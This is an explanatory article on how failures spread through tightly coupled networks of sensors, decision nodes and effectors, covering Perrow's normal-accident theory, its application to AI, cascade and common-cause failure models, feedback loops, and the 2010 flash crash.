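# Failure propagation in tightly coupled networks of AI-driven sensors and effectors

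## What is a tightly coupled network of sensors and effectors?

A tightly coupled network of sensors and effectors is a system in which instruments measure the world, people or software turn the measurements into decisions, and machines carry out those decisions with little or no pause between the steps. Examples include air defence batteries, automated stock exchanges, electricity grids and fleets of driverless cars. Such networks react faster than people can, which is usually why they are built. That speed also lets an error spread widely before anyone notices, and parts that rely on the same software or data can go wrong at the same time. Sociologists and engineers have studied accidents of this kind since the late 1970s, at first mostly in nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied their ideas to artificial intelligence.

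In an imaginary air defence site, three radars cover the same stretch of sky and send their measurements to one classifier, a program that labels each aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown. The labels go to two missile launchers, which fire at anything labelled hostile. Each radar is a *sensor*, a part that measures the world. Cameras, voltage relays and feeds of share prices are also sensors. The classifier is a *decision node*, a part that turns sensor readings into a choice of action. A human officer could also fill this role. The launchers are *effectors*, parts that act on the world. Other effectors include power switches, car brakes and trading orders.

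If an officer has to confirm every launch and usually takes two minutes, there are usually two minutes in which to catch a wrong label. Without the officer, a wrong label results in a missile launch within seconds. Removing the officer makes the site much more tightly coupled, even though the radars, the program and the launchers stay the same.

### Perrow's two axes

The vocabulary of tight coupling comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999) grew out of a position paper on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow placed systems on two scales.

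One scale runs from linear to complex interactions. In a linear interaction, parts affect each other in the planned order, or at least visibly. Complex interactions occur through branches, feedback and parts that happen to be close together, in ways that nobody planned or that operators cannot readily see. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. No designer had connected the cargo to the engines, but oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew then turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Perrow calls a system's capacity for such surprises *interactive complexity*.

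The other scale runs from loose to tight coupling. *Tight coupling* is a lack of slack or delay, so that a change in one part affects others before anyone can step in. The steps of a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, they come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Any buffer or substitute must be designed in, because there is no time to improvise one. Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, gives examples of all four combinations of the two scales.

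| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a fault halfway along does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end, and the work can wait. | University: departments affect each other in odd ways, but a substitute can teach the class and a dean can retract a bad decision. |
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: everyone understands the failure, but nobody can isolate it from the parts downstream. | Nuclear plant: failures combine in ways the operators do not understand, and they spread quickly. |

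Perrow was concerned with the bottom right corner, where he also put aircraft, weapon systems and banking. The boxes are a simplification, since he stressed that both properties come in degrees and that even in the most complex systems, most interactions are planned and visible.

A system can also become more complex and tightly coupled during an emergency. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a gas blow-out on the offshore platform Snorre A during an operation that the planners had not thought especially complex. Once gas was rising through the sea, the crew needed main power to pump heavy drilling mud into the well, but they had shut it down for fear of igniting the gas. A supply ship could not bring more mud because it might also ignite the gas. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling may be less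 fixed than Perrow implied.

### Component failures and system accidents

Most accidents are *component-failure accidents*, in which one or two parts fail and the consequences follow a path that an engineer could have predicted. A *system accident* results from several failures interacting in unforeseen ways. Perrow also called these "normal accidents" because they are inherent in the system, although he thought they were rare.

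Standard safety analysis handles single component failures much better than combinations of failures, as SINTEF points out, partly because there are far fewer single failures to examine. An analyst can take the parts one at a time and ask how each might fail. A system of 100 parts has 100 single failures, but 161,700 possible combinations of three and about 3.9 million combinations of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, and nothing distinguishes the few that are dangerous.

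Perrow's model case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, cooling water escaped as steam while the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, stayed high. No instrument measured the water over the core. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Over half of it melted, though the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects. Perrow counted four failures,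 and the crew could easily have handled any one of them by itself. The automation consisted of conventional shutdown and pump controls with no learned model, and people made the decisions that uncovered the core.

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) argues that the particular trigger of an accident matters much less than how failures interact. It rejects the simpler explanation that the plant's owners and the reactor's builder would have preferred, in which a valve broke and the operators blundered. The article also records at least eleven earlier failures of this kind of valve at other plants, and a similar accident in Ohio in 1977, but Perrow argues that a warning stands out from the noise only after the event. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a systems-safety paper, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic.

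In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the label "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, blaming management for both. Not every failure in a complex, tightly coupled system qualifies. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, describes a Patriot air defence computer that lost tracking precision when it ran too long without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had already written a patch, so the study does not classify the failure as a normal accident.

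### How AI moves a system along the axes

Learned classifiers add interactive complexity because nobody can list in advance the inputs on which they will fail. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviews experiments in which changing a single pixel made an image classifier give the wrong label. One explanation is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. If so, an operator looking at the same image would have no reason to expect an error.

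Engineers had encountered a version of this problem decades earlier in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own internal model of a machine as they run it. Such a controller could work smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle again. During the calm period, its inputs varied too little to keep the model accurate, so the model drifted. The oscillation supplied more varied data, and the model recovered. Designers could not predict the fault because it appeared only when the controller was running the real machine.

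Automated action tightens coupling by removing delay. On an assembly line, a few seconds separate one step from the next, and a worker can see a fault coming. In automated share trading, as Williams and Yampolskiy note, the market can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before an operator realises that anything is wrong. Automation also makes people worse at taking over, since they pay less attention to a task they rarely do by hand. Defense One (2015) compared malfunctioning autonomous weapons with the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and pointed out that a software "kill switch" works only while the communications link holds and the weapon still responds to commands.

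Systems that share a model are connected even if no wiring diagram shows the link. If two air defence sites a thousand kilometres apart run the same classifier, an aircraft mislabelled at one is likely to get the same wrong label at the other, even though the sites have separate radars, crews and power supplies. Wide reliance on one model, program, data source or rule is usually called *monoculture*.

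Designers can also loosen a system's coupling. According to Perrow, air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow air routes were technically feasible.

### The first applications of Perrow to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the two axes into a checklist. An analyst picks an AI component, lists everything its output can affect, and rates the coupling and complexity around each target. The risk of a system accident is low with loose coupling and linear interactions, medium with either tight coupling or complexity alone, and "catastrophic" with both. The analyst also estimates how long an output takes to take effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person looks at it, and how easily that person could correct a fault. The paper recommends an oversight component or a monitoring protocol where the delay is short and visibility or attention is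 poor, and a backup that does not use AI where nobody can correct the AI or take it offline.

One worked example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay gets the top rating for system-accident risk and a low one for physical damage, so the matrix measures how prone a system is to unexpected failures, not how much harm they would do. The ratings also depend on which harms the analyst can imagine. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars' damage, but a footnote reports that a similar machine tangled itself in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

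Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of the time in the same quarter of Perrow's chart as universities, which are complex but not tightly coupled. "Few systems pipe models together," they wrote, although they acknowledged that many language applications already did. They expected future systems to move into the same quarter as nuclear plants, and gave the example of a language model connected to a self-driving car's steering and brakes. They proposed having the passenger confirm each operation on a screen, which would reintroduce some delay. They also added two properties to Perrow's two. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain a model, whereas few can build a reactor. *Incompleteness* means that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They cited Chernobyl as a vindication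 of Perrow, although he had already rejected that view.

Neither paper was the first in the field, as Bianchi and colleagues credit earlier work by Matthijs Maas (2018) and Alan Chan (2021). Both papers also use Perrow's terms more loosely than he did. Perrow used "coupling" to describe how much slack and time a system allows, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy rate how densely the AI connects to other parts and list time delay as a separate item. Perrow's narrower meaning is more useful for sensors and effectors, because a network can have few connections and still leave no time for anyone to intervene.

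The claim that few systems join models together is now out of date, because developers routinely connect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to one another and to working software. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) is entirely about systems of such agents and constructs hypothetical risk scenarios for smart electricity grids and social welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment to explain the relevant interactions. This condition is sensible because calling a system complex and tightly coupled does not explain how it would fail.

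### Cascade, common cause and feedback loop

A large failure can develop by at least three routes, and the radar site can illustrate each of them.

In a *cascade*, each failure causes or hastens the next. For example, if three radars divide the sky between them and one breaks down, the other two take over its share. The extra load overwhelms a second, and the third cannot cope alone. The failures come in sequence, so breaking a link or adding spare capacity can stop the cascade.

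In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several components fail without the failure passing from one to another. If all three radars run the same flawed software, one unusual pattern of rain can produce the same false aircraft on every screen. Cutting the links between the radars would not prevent this, and a fourth radar of the same make would report the same false aircraft. SINTEF gives an industrial example in which one power cut disables several safety systems at once, and poor maintenance has also ruined the backup supplies.

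In a *feedback loop*, the result of an action returns as an input to the next decision. For example, a launcher fires, the radars pick up the debris, the classifier labels the debris hostile, and the launchers fire again. Engineers build many loops to damp disturbances, as a thermostat does, but a damping loop can hide a developing fault by holding the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. A loop can also do harm when no part has broken. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) extends Perrow's idea beyond his own definition to cases in which every component appears to work as intended.

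Real accidents often combine these routes. A shared flaw may disable several parts at once, and their failure may then cascade through the rest.

Much of the evidence about all three comes from rule-based automation, which follows thresholds, timers and if-then instructions that engineers wrote by hand. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003 was highly automated in this older sense. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) cites both cases as a warning for future autonomous weapons. Such cases are good evidence about speed, missing slack and hidden connections, which work the same way whatever kind of software issues the command. They are much weaker evidence about how often a learned model will be wrong, or whether two learned models will be wrong about the same thing. Answering those questions requires experiments on the models themselves.

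## How does one error spread, and why do many nodes fail at once?

Engineers and physicists have separate mathematical models for cascades, common-cause failures and feedback loops. The models are crude, but they show why a small change in a network can greatly change the damage, and why extra sensors often help less than designers expect.

### Branching

Suppose that a decision node sends its output to ten other nodes, and that each of these has a 5% chance of failing when the output is wrong. One failure then causes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 further failures on average. This average is usually written λ (lambda). The next round adds 0.25 failures, the one after that 0.125, and so on. Counting the first failure, the expected total is

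1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), if λ is below 1.

When λ is 0.5, the expected total number of failures is 2. If the chance of passing on the failure rises from 5% to 9%, λ rises to 0.9 and the expected total rises to 10. The total grows fivefold although the chance less than doubles.

This is a *branching process*, a model that researchers also use for epidemics and family trees. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) applied it to blackouts. If each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average (λ < 1), every cascade dies out. At λ = 1, every cascade still ends, but each round of failures adds one more to the average total, so the average size is infinite. Large cascades are then rare, but one of at least 10,000 failures is only ten times less likely than one of at least 100. Above 1, some cascades die out by chance, and the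 others grow until they run out of components or something relieves the stress.

The chances below assume that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent events.

| λ | Expected total | Chance that one failure grows to 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1.7% |
| 1.0 | infinite | about 8% |
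| 1.2 | infinite | about 32% |

Near the critical point, the average size of a cascade is a poor guide to the size of a typical one. When λ is 0.9, the expected total is 10 failures, but 41% of cascades end with the first failure.

In real networks, λ changes during a cascade. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) used ten years of records from a North American electricity utility and sorted 8,864 power-line outages into cascades and stages by their timing. The initial stage had 6,254 outages, the next 1,143 and the one after that 434. So λ, the ratio of outages in one stage to those in the stage before, was 0.18 at first, then 0.38, and it levelled off at about 0.75 as each cascade weakened the grid. The average over all stages was 0.29. Using that average for every stage would predict about 0.03 outages in the tenth stage after the initial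 one, but the records contain 31. Dobson and Carreras calculated that lowering λ in the early stages does the most to prevent long cascades.

Outages can occur close together without causing each other. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, tested for coincidence by assigning random times to the outages in a longer set of records. The average propagation fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so coincidence doesn't explain most of the clustering. But some of it probably comes from the weather. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, estimated that 0.5% of cascades run to ten or more generations, rising to 3.7% during storms. A storm can bring down several lines in succession without one outage causing the next, and timing alone cannot distinguish this from a true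 cascade.

Nobody has comparable records for networks of AI agents. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) treats cascades among agents as an open research problem and suggests checkpoints where a planning program rejects a model's output if the model is too uncertain. In a branching model, a checkpoint that catches half of the errors halves λ, the average number of new errors each error causes. If λ was 0.9, the expected total falls from 10 errors to 1.8.

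### Overloads, thresholds and interdependent networks

A branching process has no map, so it cannot show which nodes matter most. Three well-known models from network science add one.

A failure can spread by overloading the units that remain, as when two radars have to take over the share of a third that has broken down. If N units share a load equally, losing one raises the load on each of the others by a fraction 1/(N − 1). To survive a single loss, each of three radars therefore needs capacity 50% above its normal load, while each of eleven needs only 10%.

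Most networks share their load much less evenly. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Motter and Lai simulated networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of shortest paths through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the spare margin. When a node fails, the traffic takes new shortest paths, and any node now over capacity fails too. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

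Motter and Lai simulated cascades in networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had very many links. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing the busiest node disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with a 100% margin, more than a fifth of the network was lost. Removing a node at random usually did little, because most nodes carried little traffic. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades, even with a 5% margin.

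Decision nodes can also fail by copying each other. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes nodes that switch state permanently once the fraction of their neighbours that have switched reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 18%, one switched neighbour is enough to switch a node that has five neighbours (20%), but not a node that has six (17%). A small shock can therefore spread widely only if the nodes with five or fewer neighbours form a connected group that runs through the whole network.

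Large cascades were possible only when the network had roughly one to six neighbours per node at this threshold. With fewer links, the network is too fragmented for a cascade to spread far. With more, a single neighbour is rarely enough to change a node's state. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes just inside the upper limit. Only one trial produced a large cascade, which spread to essentially the entire network, and its initial shock was no different from the harmless ones. A long record of small, contained faults is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe.

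*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and a node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Removing some stations disables their computers, which splits the computer network into pieces. The computers in the smaller pieces then fail and disable their own stations, and failures keep passing between the two networks until no more nodes fail.

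A single network with random links, averaging four per node, keeps a large connected cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. An interdependent pair of such networks collapses after losing only about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes are still working together, and just after it almost none are. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this abrupt collapse as the main difference between interdependent networks and single ones. Hubs make random failures less harmful in a single network, but they lose this protective role in an interdependent pair, because a hub is easy to lose when its partner in the other network is poorly connected.

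### What the network models leave out

These are *topological* models, meaning they represent which nodes are connected but little or none of the physics. Electric current divides among all available routes according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, rather than following the shortest path or moving to the nearest line, so a failure in one place can overload a line far away.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared topological and power-flow models on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. They removed nodes, calculated the loss of connections to generators, a mostly topological measure, and then simulated the blackout with an approximate model of the power flows. The correlation between connection loss and blackout size was only 0.48, and for random failures it was 0.21. Many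 disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections still caused very large blackouts. The outage records of Dobson and colleagues also suggest that topology is a poor guide to how failures spread. Only 17% of steps in a cascade went to a neighbouring line, while 60% went to a line that was neither a neighbour nor the same line failing again. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles.

Adding physics to a model of interdependent networks can reverse its conclusion about whether connections do harm. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) connected a model of the Polish grid to a communications network and disabled 5% of the nodes. In a topological model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, every added connection increased the damage. But when the connections carried measurements and control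 commands, adding more made the grid more robust, because a control centre could reduce the load on a line before it failed. This held even when a loss of power could knock out communications. With physics included, connections did harm only when losing a communications node immediately shut down the grid node attached to it, an assumption Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic.

That result depends on a control centre that always picks the best response to the measurements it receives. The simulation does not include a decision node that misreads the situation and sends bad commands over the same links. A moderate number of links may also be safer than very few or very many. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a moderate number of links between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb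 extra load, but that too many links let failures spread in from outside.

The topological models still help explain why spare capacity, hubs and mutual dependence matter. But their numerical thresholds do not carry over to a real grid and would need separate testing on any network of sensors and effectors.

### Voting with shared errors

Cutting every link between the nodes would stop all of these cascades, but not a common-cause failure.

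Designers often guard against faulty sensors by voting. Suppose that three sensors each give a yes-or-no reading, that each is wrong with probability 0.01, and that the system follows the majority. If the errors are independent, there are two ways for the vote to go wrong:

- All three sensors err: 0.01³ = 0.000001.
- Exactly two err: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297.

The total is about 0.0003, which is over 30 times better than a single sensor.

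Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a software bug or heavy rain. Reliability engineers call this the *beta-factor model*, where β is the shared fraction, here 0.1. A shared error occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and always causes the vote to fail. Each sensor also has its own errors, with probability 0.009, and these cause the vote to fail with probability of about 0.00024. The total probability of failure is about 0.0012, four times what it would be if all errors were independent.

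Adding more sensors almost eliminates the independent errors but leaves the shared ones untouched.

| Sensors | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, one tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00124 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.00100 |

At the original β, adding sensors cannot bring the rate of wrong majorities in the last column below 0.001. Halving β to 0.05 brings it to about 0.0008 with only three sensors. If the sensors can be made less alike, the designer would do better to spend money on that than on buying more of them.

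β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare and a new system has no record of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains a database of common-cause failures at commercial power plants that analysts can use to estimate such figures. No equally long record exists for learned models.

The beta-factor model also overstates the risk of failure in large groups, because it assumes that every shared cause disables every sensor, when some causes may disable only a few. A fault that disables two sensors defeats a majority vote among three but not among seven. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore multiplies β by a correction factor that depends on how many sensors there are and how many must agree. With such a correction, extra sensors can still help, though they cannot remove a flaw that all of them share.

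### Averaging with correlated errors

Many systems average their readings instead of voting. Suppose N sensors estimate an aircraft's height, each with an error of variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two sensors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus a term for each ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) pairs, each contributing ρσ². Taking the average divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

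variance of the average = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²)/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not depend on N at all, so it sets a floor. An equivalent way to express this is the *effective number* of sensors, the number of independent sensors that would give an equally good average:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, 100 sensors are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. Increasing the number of sensors to 1,000 barely changes this, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 reduces 100 sensors to the equivalent of about nine.

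If each height sensor is typically off by 10 metres, the average of 100 sensors with independent errors is off by about 1 metre. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, the average is off by about 5.5 metres. An operator can't detect this from the readings alone, because the shared part of the error shifts them all together and leaves the differences between them unchanged. An operator who judged the average by how closely the sensors agreed would put its typical error at about 0.8 metres, when it is almost seven times as large. Estimating ρ requires comparing the readings with the true height on many occasions. For AI models, it requires asking several models the same questions, with known answers.

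The formula assumes that every pair of sensors has the same correlation. If sensors are instead highly correlated within families but only slightly correlated between them, adding a sensor from a new family helps much more than adding one from a family already in the network. The correlation can also change with conditions. Sensors that disagree harmlessly in clear weather may all fail in fog, and a value of ρ measured over a mostly clear year would then be far too low for foggy days.

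### Feedback, gain and delay

Whether a feedback loop settles depends on its *gain* (the size of the response compared with the reading that prompted it) and its *delay* (the time before the response takes effect or before the sensor registers it).

Imagine a water tank with a level sensor and a program that controls the valves. If the water is x millimetres too high, the program drains g times x, where g is the gain. If the water is too low, the program adds water by the same rule. After one step the error is

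new x = x − gx = (1 − g)x.

With a gain of 0.5, an error of 100 mm falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. With a gain of 1.2, the program overcorrects, but the error still shrinks, from 100 mm to −20, then 4, then −0.8. The error grows with each correction only when the gain exceeds 2.

If the sensor reading reaches the program one step late, a program with a gain of 1.2 keeps draining the tank after the level is already too low. Starting from 100, the error swings to −140, then to 191, then to −255, and the swings keep growing until the tank overflows or runs dry. This happens even though the sensor is accurate, the valves work and the program follows its rule exactly. The longer the delay, the more gently the program must respond. The largest gain at which the loop can settle drops from 2 with no delay to 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten.

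In other loops, the action pushes the reading further in the same direction, as at the air defence site whose launchers fire at the debris of earlier shots. If each launch leads to an average of 0.5 more, the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 launches, the same as for a cascade with λ = 0.5. With an average of 1.2, the firing may stop by chance, but otherwise it continues until the launchers are empty.

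Here delay has the opposite effect, because it slows the growth and gives people time to act. If a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and a round takes one second, it is about 56,000 times as large after a minute. If each round takes a minute, the same growth takes an hour, which is usually long enough for someone to switch the system off.

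## How did automated trading turn a sell order into a flash crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was about 9% below the previous day's close, although no single piece of news explained the fall. The standard account of this *flash crash* is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published it jointly that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's narrative and adds an analysis of trading records from the futures market where the fall began.

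### From one sell order to a market-wide fall

The contract traded in that market, the E-mini, follows the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Selling E-minis is a quick way to insure a portfolio of shares against a general fall. Bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled investors that day when, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an investment manager began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

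A program placed the orders, targeting 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". According to the joint report, the same manager had sold a similar amount within the previous year, using a mix of human traders and programs that took price and time into account. That sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, while this one took about 20 minutes.

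Several other automated rules then reacted to the sales and to each other.

| Participant | Sensor reading | Decision rule | Effector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program | E-mini trading volume in the previous minute | Sell 9% of that volume at any price | Sell orders for futures |
| High-frequency traders | Futures prices, waiting orders and their own holdings | Buy and sell rapidly, and never hold much | Buy and sell orders for futures |
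| Arbitrageurs (traders who exploit price gaps) | Prices of futures and of the matching shares | Buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other | Paired orders in two markets |
| Share-trading firms' systems | Size of price moves, and the firm's own losses | Pause when a move exceeds a limit | Withdrawal of buy and sell offers |
| Customers' stop-loss orders | Latest share price | Sell once the price falls to a chosen level | Sell orders for shares |
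| Futures exchange | Price that the next trades would reach | Pause if stop orders would move it too far | Five-second halt in trading |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade many times a second and usually keep what they buy only briefly. They were among the first buyers of the manager's contracts. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they then began selling. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, yet added only about 200 to their holdings. The joint report compares this rapid buying and reselling to passing a hot potato.

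The sell program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, and sold faster as volume rose. Volume was a poor sensor for this because contracts passing back and forth between the same few firms raise it without adding buyers who want to keep the contracts.

To see how this feedback loop works, suppose 1,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program responds by selling 90 in the next. If each of those 90 changes hands five times within the minute, they add 450 to the volume, and the program sells about 40 more. As this repeats, total volume reaches about 1,800, including the original 1,000. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the added volume exceeds the volume that caused it, and the loop grows until the program has nothing left to sell. The real loop was messier because other people were also buying and selling.

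By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained in the market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace until then, the program alone could have filled them in under half a minute.

The fall had already spread to shares because arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or a fund that tracks the same index. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused trading when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but when many firms paused together, there were almost no buyers for customers' sell orders. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept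 them.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange restarted the market with an auction. Prices steadied almost at once and began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The pause applied only to futures, however, and many shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

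The sell program, the stop-loss orders and the exchange's pause all followed rules that people had written. The trading firms kept their programs secret, and some may have used statistical models fitted to past prices. Neither the joint report nor Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the crash to a learned model.

### The dispute over causes

The joint report treats the sell program as the trigger in a market already short of buyers. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) likewise found "no one culprit", but said the markets went into shock when the program started.

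CME Group (2010), the company that runs the E-mini market, defended the seller the day after the joint report came out. The seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the pause, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

The 1.3% is a weak argument because total volume counts a contract again every time someone resells it. A better comparison is with the number of contracts short-term traders were willing to hold, which Kirilenko and colleagues put at no more than 6,000 at any time over the four days they studied. That is less than a tenth of what the manager wanted to sell. The program's design also partly explains its low share during the steepest fall. It worked from the previous minute's volume, so its share of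 current sales dropped whenever trading sped up.

CME Group's point about rising prices is stronger. After the pause, the program sold its last 40,000 contracts in roughly seven minutes, about twice as fast as it had sold the first 35,000, but the market still recovered. So fast selling was not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the three days before it, and labelled the 16 most active short-term traders "High Frequency Traders". About 15 of these accounts did 34% of the trading on an average day before the crash and 29% on the day itself. Their holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and prices was the same during the crash as before it. The slower short-term traders,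 whom the study calls "Market Makers", did change their behaviour.

This finding is evidence against the idea that high-frequency programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy, but they may still have made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further, and a trading rule that is harmless on a quiet day can do damage when buyers are scarce. The study makes no claim about cause and effect, since holdings and prices influence each other. It is also not wholly independent of the official account, because the regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of the study.

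Kirilenko and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, based on economic theory. Short-term traders can absorb only a limited imbalance between buyers and sellers, and those in the E-mini had no obligation to keep buying. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The gap was several times larger than the high-frequency traders' capacity, so prices had to fall until other buyers stepped in. Most of the excess went to traders who could sell shares at the same time, which fits the spread of the crash into the share market.

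Other researchers disagree even about how the manager's program traded. The data company Nanex argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less aggressive seller than the official account implies. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were meant to execute immediately at the best available price. They suggested that the normal link between futures and share prices may have broken down, leaving the E-mini without its usual arbitrage buyers.

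Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) named a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in Britain. It charged him with *spoofing*, placing orders with the intention of cancelling them in order to mislead other traders. One of his programs kept four to six very large sell orders in the market and moved them with the price, so that they stayed at least three or four price steps above the best offer, where almost nobody could accept them. Other traders' programs used the list of waiting orders to estimate supply and demand, so his orders made them overestimate how much was really for sale. The effect was like sending false readings to every sensor in a network at once.

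Sarao admitted the conduct in a 2016 settlement. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but sold only 81 contracts. The false orders made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders. He agreed to pay more than $38 million and pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

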